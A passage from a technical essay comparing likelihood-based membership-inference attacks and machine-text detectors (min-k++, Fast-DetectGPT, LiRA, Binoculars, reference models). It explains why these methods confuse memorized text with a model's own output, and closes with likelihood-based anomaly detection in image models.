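They argue that a text and its neighbors should be about equally likely under any plausible model of language, so a much lower loss on the original could "only be a result of overfitting". This claim is too strong, because "as soon as possible" is more likely than "as soon as feasible" under any good model of English, whether or not the model trained on a particular letter containing the first phrase.

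DetectGPT is a stronger counterexample because it uses the same comparison to detect machine text. It rewrites parts of a text and measures how far the target model's log-probability falls. It treats a large fall as evidence that the model wrote the text, since sampling tends to select wordings the model prefers. Shi and colleagues call the two methods identical. The methods can differ in how they alter the text, but when Koike and colleagues used the same rewriting settings for both, their AUCs were exactly the same in every test.

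Suppose that replacing "People" with "Citizens" in the preamble raises its log-loss from 0.2 to 0.9 nats. In a paragraph the model wrote about a museum, replacing "nine o'clock" with "ten o'clock" might raise the log-loss from 0.8 to 1.5 nats. Both increases are 0.7 nats, so the neighborhood attack would classify both texts as training data, and DetectGPT would classify both as machine-written.

Fast-DetectGPT avoids the rewriting. It compares each token with the alternatives that a model would have sampled at that position. If the target model both proposes and scores the alternatives, and each alternative follows the original text up to that point, the score is

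$$F(x)=\frac{\sum_t\left(\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

Fast-DetectGPT uses the same $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ as min-k++, but it adds up the differences over all the tokens before dividing, while min-k++ divides at each token and keeps only the lowest scores. Fast-DetectGPT is for finding machine text and min-k++ is for finding training data, but both measure how far a text's log-likelihood exceeds its expected value under the model.

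### Three versions of one sentence

The ferry sentence can show how these corrections affect memorized and generated text. Suppose that after heavy training on this sentence, the model gives each of its words a probability of 0.91 and each alternative 0.01. For generated text, suppose the model writes "the old train left late" by choosing the most likely word each time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the predictions at each position stay as they were in the table.

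| Version | Log-loss | Min-k | Min-k++ | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human text | 1.12 | −1.61 | −0.49 | 0.39 |
| Memorized human text | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| The model's own output | 0.62 | −1.15 | 0.42 | 1.41 |

Every method scores both the memorized sentence and the model's output as more familiar than the new human text. The order of those two varies by method, but it comes from the invented probabilities. If the model were as confident when writing as when reciting, each of its words would also have a probability of 0.91, and all four scores would be the same for both sentences. Each correction here uses only the predictions and the words that occurred, so it can't separate two texts that are alike in both respects.

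### The same methods on both tasks

Koike and colleagues tested how well methods for detecting membership in the training data carry over to detecting machine-generated text, and vice versa. They proved that the two tasks share one best test, which suggests that a good approximation to it should work for both. They ran 15 methods on both tasks. For membership they used MIMIR, with five kinds of text and five Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For detection they used RAID, a benchmark of human and machine texts, with eight kinds of text and three open models. In the detection tests, each method could use the probabilities of the model that wrote the machine texts.

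These are the AUCs for Wikipedia text, with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as the target for membership:

| Method | Membership | Detection, GPT-2 XL | Detection, MPT-30B-Chat | Detection, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.565 | 0.914 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Zlib | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Neighborhood attack and DetectGPT | 0.577 | 0.937 | 0.824 | 0.886 |
| Min-k | 0.578 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
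| Min-k++ | 0.607 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.629 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Min-k, which Shi and colleagues designed to find training data, is barely better than guessing at doing so but almost perfect at finding generated text. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector of generated text, is better at finding training data than any of the membership inference methods in the table.

Koike and colleagues then ranked all 15 methods by their average AUC on each task. The rank correlation between the two tasks, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66. It was 0.78 among the ten methods that did best on membership. Binoculars, which compares two models, was the best method on average for both tasks.

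With only 15 methods, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Several of the methods are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent methods would. Many differences in membership AUC are only a percentage point or two, so the ranking by AUC is unstable. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a better correction of this type will separate memorized from generated text, because the stronger methods here tend to respond to both.

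### Zlib and the compressibility of generated text

Zlib is the clearest exception in the benchmark. It came tenth of the 15 methods on membership and fourteenth on detection. On scientific abstracts from MPT-30B-Chat, dividing log-loss by the text's compressed size reduced the AUC from 0.986 to 0.470. On Reddit posts, the AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.509.

Koike and colleagues attribute this to generated text compressing well. Members and non-members are both human writing and compress about equally well, so dividing log-loss by compressed size does little harm in membership inference. In a sample of 3,000 texts from each benchmark, they found that machine text compressed better than human text. Machine text then has both a lower log-loss and a smaller compressed size, so the ratio can be the same as for human text. The same effect would explain why zlib, unlike the other attacks, did not misclassify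 generated text as training data in Naseh and Mireshghallah's experiment.

If this were always so, zlib could help with the confound. A text with a low log-loss but an ordinary zlib score would probably be generated, and a text with both low would probably be memorized. But Creanga and Dinu found that machine texts compressed less well than human texts in a sample of 200 texts from another benchmark, M4. Under gzip, which uses the same compression method as zlib, machine texts shrank to 58.7% of their original size on average and human texts to 54.1%. The machine texts were still easier to predict, with a perplexity of 30.2 under GPT-2, compared with 40.0 for the human texts. Dividing log-loss by compressed size would therefore widen the gap. With these averages, the log-loss of machine text is about 8% lower than that of human text before the division and about 15% lower after it.

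Both measurements can be right, because the generators were different. Most of the machine text in M4 came from Bloomz, which Koike and colleagues did not use. Creanga and Dinu suggest that models produce safe continuations but use a wider vocabulary than people do. Length may also matter. The machine texts in their data contained fewer verbs than the human ones, so they were probably shorter, and a compressor finds fewer repetitions in a short text. Either way, the direction of the zlib correction depends on the generator and the kind of text, so an investigator who doesn't know where a text came from can't rely on it.

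### Shuffling the text

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) alters the text much more drastically than DetectGPT does. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the whole text is a single sentence. A small model, GPT-Neo by default, computes the text's perplexity before and after shuffling. The detector combines the two perplexities in several ways, including their sum, difference and ratio.

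For each kind of text, such as news or reviews, La Cava and Tagarelli fit one distribution of each measure to known human texts and another to known machine texts. They classify a new text by majority vote, with each measure counting as one vote for the distribution that makes its value more likely. They expected shuffling to disrupt machine text more than human text, because models produce smooth local transitions without an overall plan. In their data, the perplexities of machine texts were similar to one another before shuffling and varied more afterward.

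This detector's result on memorized text probably depends on how the text divides into sentences. The preamble is a single sentence, so the detector shuffles its words, which might raise its perplexity from 1.2 to 600, a ratio of 500. In a famous speech with many sentences, the detector shuffles the sentences instead, and GPT-Neo could still predict the rest of each sentence from its first few words. If the first three tokens of a 20-token sentence have a total loss of 9 nats and the others have a loss of 0.05 nats each, the shuffled speech has a perplexity of only 1.6, compared with perhaps 1.05 before shuffling. The ratio, also about 1.6, could look ordinary even though both perplexities are extremely low.

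The detector can abstain when neither distribution fits a measure, which would be the right result for the preamble. But if only some of the measures fall outside the fitted range, the detector still uses the others. The speech's ratio might therefore determine the result, although it is weak evidence of who wrote the speech. The fitted distributions also have the same weakness as a threshold, because they describe the population that supplied the examples, and ordinary news and reviews contain few memorized texts.

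### The size and pattern of the excess

Even if memorized text and the model's own output both exceed the model's expected log-likelihood, they might do so by different amounts, because the excess is limited by the model's entropy. Surprisal cannot fall below zero, so the excess cannot be larger than the entropy. When a model recites memorized text, its entropy falls along with its surprisal, so subtracting the expectation removes part of the effect of memorization as well as the effect of the text's difficulty.

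Memorizing the ferry sentence lowers its log-loss by 1.03 nats per token, from 1.12 to 0.09, but it also lowers the average entropy from 1.31 nats to 0.50. The excess of entropy over log-loss therefore grows only from 0.19 to 0.41 nats, so the correction keeps about a fifth of the effect it is meant to measure. The excess for the model's own sentence is larger, at 0.69 nats.

A small excess with very low entropy might therefore indicate recitation, while a larger excess with higher entropy might indicate generation at a low temperature. Post-training undermines this distinction because it can narrow a model's predictions so much that the model's own output also has very low entropy and a small excess.

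At temperature 1, the corrected scores can separate memorized text from text the model generated. Each token the model samples has an expected score of zero, however low the entropy, so Fast-DetectGPT scores for the model's own output average about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1. A recited text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.91, would score 3.1, even though its log-loss could be the same as that of a generated text. This advantage over log-loss disappears at lower temperatures, where the model's own output also scores above zero on average, and an investigator often doesn't know the temperature.

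Memorized text is often hard for the model to predict at the opening and then suddenly easy, as in the preamble, which offers another clue. This pattern disappears if the opening is in the prompt. The model may also assign a probability near 1 to a name or date that nobody could guess from the preceding words. But it can assign an equally high probability to a date in its own output if it learned the date from many documents or wrote it a few lines earlier.

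To treat such certainty as suspicious, an investigator has to know how predictable the date would be to a model not trained on the text. The target model cannot provide that estimate if training on the text has already changed its predictions.

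## Comparison with a reference model

A reference model that never trained on a text can estimate how predictable its names and dates are without memorization. The basic score is the target's log-loss on the text, $\ell_M$, minus the reference's log-loss, $\ell_R$:

$$S(x)=\ell_M(x)-\ell_R(x)=-\frac{1}{L}\log\frac{P_M(x)}{P_R(x)}$$

A negative score means that the target model assigns the text a higher likelihood than the reference model does. Anything that makes the text equally hard for both models to predict, such as a rare surname or a missing prompt, cancels out. The score still includes the effects of every difference between the two models, and memorization of the text is only one such difference.

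The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference. *TRAP* considers the extreme case of a reference that gives every token the same probability. The score is then the target's log-loss minus a constant, so nothing useful cancels. A general-purpose language model cancels ordinary grammar and common knowledge, but not what the target learned about a specialized subject. For a closer match, *TRAP* proposes splitting the training data at random into two halves, training a model on each half in the same way, and using each model as the other's reference. Patterns that occur in both halves then cancel, leaving the details found in only one.

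Subtracting a reference also approximates the best test from Koike and colleagues' proof, using $P_R(x)$ to estimate the unknown $P_Q(x)$. Even with a perfect estimate, that test could not in general distinguish memorization from generation. A reference can help only if memorization and generation raise the ratio by different amounts.

### Clean and exposed references

A clean reference did not train on the text it scores, and an exposed reference did. Here are the invented log-losses from before, with one reference of each kind added:

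| Kind of text | Target | Clean reference | Score with clean reference | Exposed reference | Score with exposed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human text | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Human text seen once | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Memorized human text | 0.8 | 3.0 | −2.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| The target's own output | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Another model's output | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

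The memorized human text and the target's own output have the same log-loss under the target but different log-losses under the clean reference. The reference was not trained on the memorized text, so it gives that text the same 3.0 nats as any new human text. It predicts the target's output almost as well as the target does, because machine text tends to be predictable for other models too. Subtracting the reference's log-loss from the target's therefore separates the two texts, with any threshold between −2.2 and −0.4.

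The target's own output still outranks the human text seen once, at −0.4 against −0.1. The direction of this error does not depend on the invented numbers. If the target samples at temperature 1, the average score of its output is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_M}\left[S(x)\right]=-\frac{1}{L}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M\,\|\,P_R)$$

This is below zero for any reference that differs from the target. If the divergence per token is larger than the small effect of one training pass, the score ranks the model's own output as more likely to be training data than the actual training data.

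If the reference model was also trained on the memorized text, comparing the two models no longer reveals the memorization. Both models assign the text 0.8 nats, so it scores zero, just like new human text. An auditor who believed the reference was clean would conclude that the target had not memorized the text. Only the target's own output now has a nonzero score, so the test detects text the target generated instead of its training data.

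Even a clean reference works only if memorization lowers the target's log-loss by clearly more than the two models' log-losses differ on the target's own output. Suppose the target is a heavily post-trained assistant and the reference is a base model that trained on neither text. The assistant's replies might have a log-loss of 0.3 under the assistant and 1.6 under the base model, a score of −1.3. A human passage that the assistant has partly memorized might have log-losses of 1.7 and 3.0, which gives the same score, so the score cannot distinguish the passage from the replies.

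### Why reference attacks recover on other models' text

The table also explains a puzzling result from Naseh and Mireshghallah. Their reference attack on GPT-Neo separated members from non-members about as well when GPT-3.5 wrote the non-members as when humans did, but its ranking almost completely reversed when GPT-Neo wrote them. GPT-Neo had probably memorized the members only weakly, so their scores would be around −0.1. Text from another model scores about zero and ranks below the members, while the target's own output scores −0.4 and ranks above them.

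The cancellation is less exact in practice than in the table. On arXiv papers, the reference attack had an AUC of 0.655 against human non-members, but 0.892 against text from GPT-3.5 and 0.924 against text from Llama 3.1. The members were the same each time, so the AUC probably rose because the reference model predicted the generated texts better than GPT-Neo did. If another model's text had a loss of 0.9 nats under the reference and 1.1 under the target, it would score +0.2 and look even less like training data than new human writing.

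The attack errs in the other direction when the generator resembles the target more than the reference does. On Wikipedia text, the attack tended to rank Pythia's output above the members. Pythia and GPT-Neo were both trained on the Pile, so they may share tendencies that the reference lacks.

### LiRA

A score of −0.1 from a single reference is hard to interpret, because two training runs can differ by that much on a text that neither run included. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore use many references. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, starts by training models on random samples of the kind of data the target trained on, arranged so that half of the models train on the text $x$ and half do not. Each model scores the text. The investigator then fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the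 text and another to the scores from models trained without it, and compares how well each distribution fits the target's score $s$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

LiRA applies the Neyman–Pearson test to the two hypotheses in membership inference, with each trained model reduced to one number. The full test requires the probability of the target's exact parameters under each hypothesis, which nobody can calculate. Counterfactual memorization uses only the difference between the averages of the same two groups of models, while LiRA also uses their spread.

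Suppose a diary entry has an average log-loss of 3.00 nats under models trained without it and 2.90 under models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If its log-loss under the target is 2.88, the likelihood ratio is about 16 in favor of membership. For a standard legal disclaimer, the averages might be 1.00 and 0.98 with the same spread, so a target log-loss of 0.95 gives a ratio of only 1.4. The diary entry's loss is much stronger evidence of membership, even though the disclaimer's loss is far lower.

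Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA mostly on image classifiers, but also on a small GPT-2 model trained with 20 passes over half a million sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 1.4% of the members. Log-loss alone identified 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. An earlier method, which subtracts the average log-loss of models trained without the text, identified 1.1%. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore came from having a baseline for each text, and modeling the spread added little. Modeling the spread helped much more on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where LiRA identified 8.4% of members and the earlier method 1.3%.

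An "offline" version of LiRA trains only reference models that exclude the text and checks whether the target's score is unusually high for such a model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack with the same number of models, so these models are enough for most of LiRA's power. The attack also worked equally well when the reference models' training data came from the same source as the target's but didn't overlap with it.

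LiRA's two hypotheses do not include the possibility that the target generated the text. LiRA assumes that if the target did not train on the text, its score is a typical draw from the scores of other models that did not train on it. This assumption is reasonable for a text chosen without reference to the target, but it fails for text sampled from the target, because sampling favors wordings to which the target assigns higher probability than other models do.

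For example, suppose models trained without the target's output have an average log-loss of 1.2 nats on it, the same as the clean reference, and models trained with it average 1.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target's log-loss is 0.8, LiRA would favor membership by a factor of about 1.2 million, although the target never trained on the text. An investigator could catch this error by checking the fit. The target's log-loss is six standard deviations below even the average for models trained with the text, so neither hypothesis describes it well.

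### Strong attacks on language models

LiRA relies on a difference between the two groups of models, and careful training makes that difference small. In *TRAP*'s split-half design, the target's average advantage over its reference on training texts equals the target's test loss minus its training loss. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that LiRA's success on classifiers depends strongly on the ratio of test loss to training loss. A language model trained on a huge dataset in one pass has nearly equal training and test losses, so comparing it with even a good reference reveals little about a typical text.

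In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the later version of their study of strong attacks, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much LiRA can still recover. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models on subsets of C4, a collection of web pages, a scale that explains why few others have attempted the experiment. For each attack they fixed a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it, so each text was a member for about half of the models. Most attacks used 128 references. Going from 128 to 256 references trained with the text improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

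Each target in the main experiment trained for one pass on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Larger models were not consistently easier to attack, but in this experiment they also trained on more data. When Hayes and colleagues trained every size of model on the same 8.3 million texts, the share of members identified at a fixed false positive rate rose steadily with model size. Repetition also made attacks more successful. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its dataset, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.797 after ten passes.

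Verdicts on single texts were much less reliable than these averages suggest. For many training texts, the probability of a correct verdict was close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.14 on average across target models. Shuffling the training data differently could change the verdict, partly because a text leaves a weaker trace if it appears early in training. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many individual decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, including some that happen to be correct.

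Confident predictions of membership were also often wrong. In a pool where half of the texts were members, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for the 140-million-parameter model were not. If only one candidate in a hundred had been a member, about 2.4% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

None of the 713 members was memorized well enough for the model to recite it. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability of the next 50. Even the easiest member would have required about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating the continuation. LiRA's low AUCs therefore concern texts whose log-loss shifts very little, so they are not evidence that a clean reference would fail on the Constitution, where the shift may be several nats per token.

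### Binoculars

Membership inference uses the reference to score the words that occur. Binoculars, the machine-text detector that Hans and colleagues developed, instead uses a second model to estimate how surprising a machine's choice of words would have been. Its two models are Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of Falcon-7B with further training to follow instructions. The score is a ratio:

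$$B(x)=\frac{-\sum_t\log p_I(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_t\sum_v p_F(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log p_I(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $p_I$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities given by Falcon-7B-Instruct and Falcon-7B. The numerator is the text's log-loss, and the denominator is the log-loss expected from Falcon-7B-Instruct if Falcon-7B had chosen each token. Hans and colleagues call the ratio perplexity divided by cross-perplexity, although both quantities are logarithms.

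Suppose that at one position Falcon-7B gives "train" a probability of 0.6 and "ferry" 0.4, while Falcon-7B-Instruct gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The expected surprise is 0.78 nats. If the text has "train", the actual surprise is 0.22 nats and the ratio at this position is 0.29. If it has "ferry", the surprise is 1.61 nats and the ratio is 2.07. Binoculars sums the actual surprises and the expected surprises separately over the whole text, divides the first sum by the second, and labels the text machine-written if the result is below 0.901.

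The division is meant to account for prompts that the detector doesn't have. In GPT-4's paragraph about the capybara astrophysicist, the strange topic raises both the expected and the actual surprise. The ratio is 0.73, so Binoculars correctly labels the paragraph machine-written.

Hans and colleagues also scored eleven famous texts that language models might have memorized:

| Text | Log-loss | Expected log-loss | Score | Flagged as machine-written? |
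|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.760 | Yes |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.810 | Yes |
| Snippet from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.845 | Yes |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.917 | No |
| Oscar Wilde quotation | 2.92 | 3.08 | 0.949 | No |
| Snippet from *White Night* | 2.69 | 2.81 | 0.956 | No |
| "Wish You Were Here" | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.964 | No |
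| Snippet from a Harry Potter book | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.965 | No |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.989 | No |
| Snippet from *Crime and Punishment* | 2.88 | 2.91 | 0.989 | No |
| "To Fall in Love With You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.010 | No |

Only the Constitution, the speech and "Blowin' in the Wind" have low log-losses. The passages from novels have log-losses between 2.6 and 2.9 nats, not far below that of "To Fall in Love With You", a Bob Dylan song that was never released. The table therefore tests Binoculars on only three memorized texts, and Binoculars flags two of them.

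"Blowin' in the Wind" passes with a score only 0.016 above the threshold, though Hans and colleagues describe the verdict as confident. The song's expected log-loss is almost the same as the speech's, and its actual log-loss is just 0.12 nats higher, yet the two texts get opposite labels.

The third flagged text, from *Cosmos*, has a log-loss similar to the novels', so memorization is not an obvious explanation. Its actual log-loss is 0.44 nats below its expected log-loss, the largest gap in the table. The Constitution's gap is only 0.21 nats, but its score is lower because Binoculars divides by the expected log-loss, which is much smaller for the Constitution.

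The ratio can even make memorized text look like generated text when plain log-loss distinguishes them. Binoculars scores the Constitution at 0.76 and the capybara paragraph at 0.73, which makes them nearly equally machine-like, although their log-losses under Falcon-7B-Instruct are 0.67 and 2.20 nats.

### What the Falcon models' shared pretraining explains

Falcon-7B-Instruct started from Falcon-7B, so each has trained on whatever the other memorized in pretraining. In a plain subtraction, this would make Falcon-7B an exposed reference. The effect on Binoculars is more complicated. Take a single memorized word in a vocabulary of ten. An exposed model gives the word a probability of 0.91 and each alternative 0.01, and a clean model gives every word 0.1:

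| Model that scores the text | Second model | Log-loss | Expected log-loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Exposed | Clean | 0.09 | 4.15 | 0.02 |
| Clean | Exposed | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| Clean | Clean | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

When both models have memorized the word, the expected log-loss falls along with the actual one. This raises the ratio from 0.02 to 0.19, still far below the threshold. Shared pretraining could therefore explain why "Blowin' in the Wind" narrowly passes, but it doesn't fully protect a text that both models predict with confidence. Using a clean model for the scoring would fix the error, while replacing only the second model with a clean one would make it worse.

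This explanation is plausible but untested, because Hans and colleagues report results on the famous texts only for the Falcon pair. They suggest that Binoculars can detect text from models other than Falcon because modern language models probably train largely on data from similar periods of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. If so, most other models' training data would include the Constitution too.

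### Recent tests of Binoculars

Binoculars still does well on some benchmarks. *kNNProxy* (2026) reports that it had an average AUC of 0.974 on the Mix8 benchmark, and 0.990 after Falcon-7B-Instruct was adjusted to behave more like the generator. In the original paper, Binoculars was 99.67% accurate on essays by learners of English, both before and after their grammar was corrected. But its performance depends heavily on the generator. Hans and colleagues found that it missed 3% of a sample from Gemini and 58% of a sample from GPT-4.

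*Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found a similar contrast, with scores of 97.5 out of 100 on ChatGPT's essays and 44.6 on Claude's. Binoculars averaged about 5 on answers to TruthfulQA benchmark questions. One possible cause is the denominator's assumption that the two scoring models resemble each other more than a human writer resembles either. The ratio becomes less useful when this assumption weakens, which *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) notes can happen as generators become more human-like in how well their text fits the scoring model's predictions.

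Tests on Kazakh writing show how much depends on the pair of models. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* ran Binoculars with three pairs, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

| Pair | AUC | Machine texts caught at a threshold set for 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.509 | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.931 | 50.3% |

The formula and the texts were the same, so the whole difference comes from the pair of models. Gemma may have had an unfair advantage, since two of the four generators were Gemini models and Google builds Gemma with Gemini's technology. The pair also determined whether Binoculars was a better choice than Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT easily beat Binoculars with Llama, where it had an AUC of 0.814, but it reached only 0.761 with Gemma.

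Creanga and Dinu report an AUC of 0.217 for Binoculars on English text, most of it from Bloomz, which would mean that it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than machine text. But a low Binoculars score indicates machine text, so if the analysis counted high scores as machine-like, the correct AUC would be 0.783.

Damage to the text also makes the ratio less accurate. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), Binoculars had an AUC of 0.976 on clean text and 0.788 after random replacement of 5% to 50% of the tokens. Clipping extreme values raised the AUC on the damaged text to 0.951, with almost no loss on clean text. The AUC of plain log-likelihood fell further, from 0.871 to 0.427.

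### Conditions for a valid reference

A reference model for detecting memorization must not have trained on the text. It should otherwise match the target model in data and ability, and it should not have trained on the target's outputs.

It is hard to rule out that a reference model has seen a public text. Removing the Constitution from a training set also means removing textbooks that quote it, court opinions that cite it and many near-copies. An investigator can search the training data for these only if the developer has released it. A model that finished training before the text was written cannot have seen it, so an older model can serve as the reference for a recent news article, but not for the Constitution, which was written in 1787.

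A reference model can still be useful, however, even if its undisclosed training data included the text. If the target gives a human text 0.8 nats and the reference gives it 3.0, the reference has not memorized the text well enough to affect the comparison. Falcon-7B-Instruct may well have been trained on *A Tale of Two Cities*, but at 2.72 nats on the first chapter it could still serve as a reference for a larger model that recites it. When both models give a text a high likelihood and the score is near zero, the score cannot show whether both have memorized the text or neither has.

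Differences in training data or ability between the target and the reference can produce false evidence of memorization. If the reference predicts Kazakh poorly, the target's own Kazakh output might have a log-loss of 0.8 under the target and 3.0 under the reference, the same values as the memorized human text in the invented table. The same problem occurs with new names if the reference is old, and with an assistant's style if the reference is a base model. An investigator can measure this difference on similar texts that the target never trained on and subtract it, but this again requires a fair set of unseen texts. A close match between the models matters less when the target has strongly memorized the text, because an error of a few tenths of a nat is small compared with a gap of two nats. For text seen once, an error of that size is larger than the signal.

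Training the reference on the target's outputs brings it closer to the target on generated text. The own-output score moves from −0.4 toward zero, which by itself would make memorized text easier to separate. But if the outputs include recited passages, the reference learns those passages and becomes exposed, even if its developers removed the originals from its data. This can also happen by accident when the reference trains on web pages that contain the target's replies.

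The conditions conflict for current models. The closest match to a post-trained model is another model built on the same base, but it has the same pretraining data. A model from another developer has different data, though that data probably includes the same famous documents. An old or small model is less likely to have memorized the text, but it is also a worse match.

Organizations that fine-tune a model on private records can get a clean reference much more easily. If the records were never public, the model before fine-tuning is one, and the two halves in *TRAP* give a closer match but require one additional training run. A developer could do the same for pretraining by training a second model without selected texts, but Hayes and colleagues stopped at about a billion parameters because each attack needs many such models. Outsiders who want to test a leading commercial model on a famous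 text have no reference they can show to be both clean and comparable.

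## Anomaly detection when the anomaly is familiar

A low log-loss can mislead an investigator about where a text came from and also hide that something is wrong with it. Anomaly detection means finding inputs that differ from normal data. The usual likelihood method trains a generative model on the normal data and flags any new input whose likelihood is too low. For text, this means flagging any text whose log-loss is above a cutoff.

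Suppose a company's ordinary emails have normally distributed log-losses with a mean of 3.0 nats and a standard deviation of 0.5. A rule that flags any email above 4.16 nats will flag 1% of them. A harmless email full of part numbers might have a log-loss of 4.5, so the rule flags it. A scam message that appears on thousands of web pages might have a log-loss of 0.8, so the rule passes it and scores it as more normal than almost any ordinary email.

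### House numbers that score as more normal than photographs

Researchers first studied this failure closely in image models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on one set of images and scored images from another. They measured surprise in bits per dimension, which is the log-loss per color value, in bits instead of nats:

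| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 pictures. The gap was 1.075 bits per color value, or about 3,300 bits for an image with 3,072 values. Two other types of model gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models did not fix the problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

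Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the pixel values. The two datasets have similar average colors, but pixels in the house-number images vary less around that average, where the model's density is high. Moving the pixels of any image toward middle gray raised its likelihood. Their mathematical analysis is an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, but for several pairs of datasets it correctly predicts which one gets the higher likelihood.

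Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, describe the same tendency in terms of complexity. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Across a dozen datasets, likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated negatively with compressed file size, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. File size alone would therefore have detected anomalies about as well as the models did.

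### The most likely sequence is not a typical one

An input can have a higher likelihood than all normal inputs and still be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. An observer who saw 100 heads would have good reason to suspect a different coin, but a threshold that flags low-likelihood sequences could not flag this one without flagging every other sequence too.

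The typical set contains the sequences whose log-loss is close to the entropy of the source, which here is 0.325 nats per toss. A sequence with 90 heads has exactly this log-loss, while one with 100 heads has a log-loss of only 0.105. Long sequences drawn from the source almost always fall in the typical set, even though its members are not the most likely sequences.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that house numbers resemble the run of heads. Their model gives house numbers a high density but never generates images that look like them. They compare this to a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, where the density is highest at the center but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations from it.

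Researchers disagree about whether typical sets are the whole explanation. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises the possibility that the models instead estimate the density of unfamiliar images incorrectly. It notes that some energy-based models, a different type of model, do give these anomalies a lower likelihood.

### What the repairs assume

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an input into background, such as the black area around a digit, and meaningful content. They train a second model, the background model $p_B$, on copies of the normal data in which they have replaced some of the values at random, usually 10% to 20%. The score is the log of a likelihood ratio, like the score with a reference model for text, and a low value indicates an anomaly:

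$$\log\frac{p_M(x)}{p_B(x)}$$

Suppose a picture of a digit has 650 black background pixels and 134 others, while a picture of a shirt has 400 and 384. The main model, trained on clothing, and the background model both have a loss of 0.1 nats on each background pixel. On each other pixel, the main model has a loss of 3.0 nats in the shirt and 3.5 in the digit, while the background model has a loss of 3.5 in both. The digit's total loss under the main model is 534 nats and the shirt's is 1,192, so the digit appears more normal by likelihood alone. The log ratio of the main model's likelihood to the background model's is 0 for the digit and 192 for the shirt, which correctly ranks the shirt as more normal.

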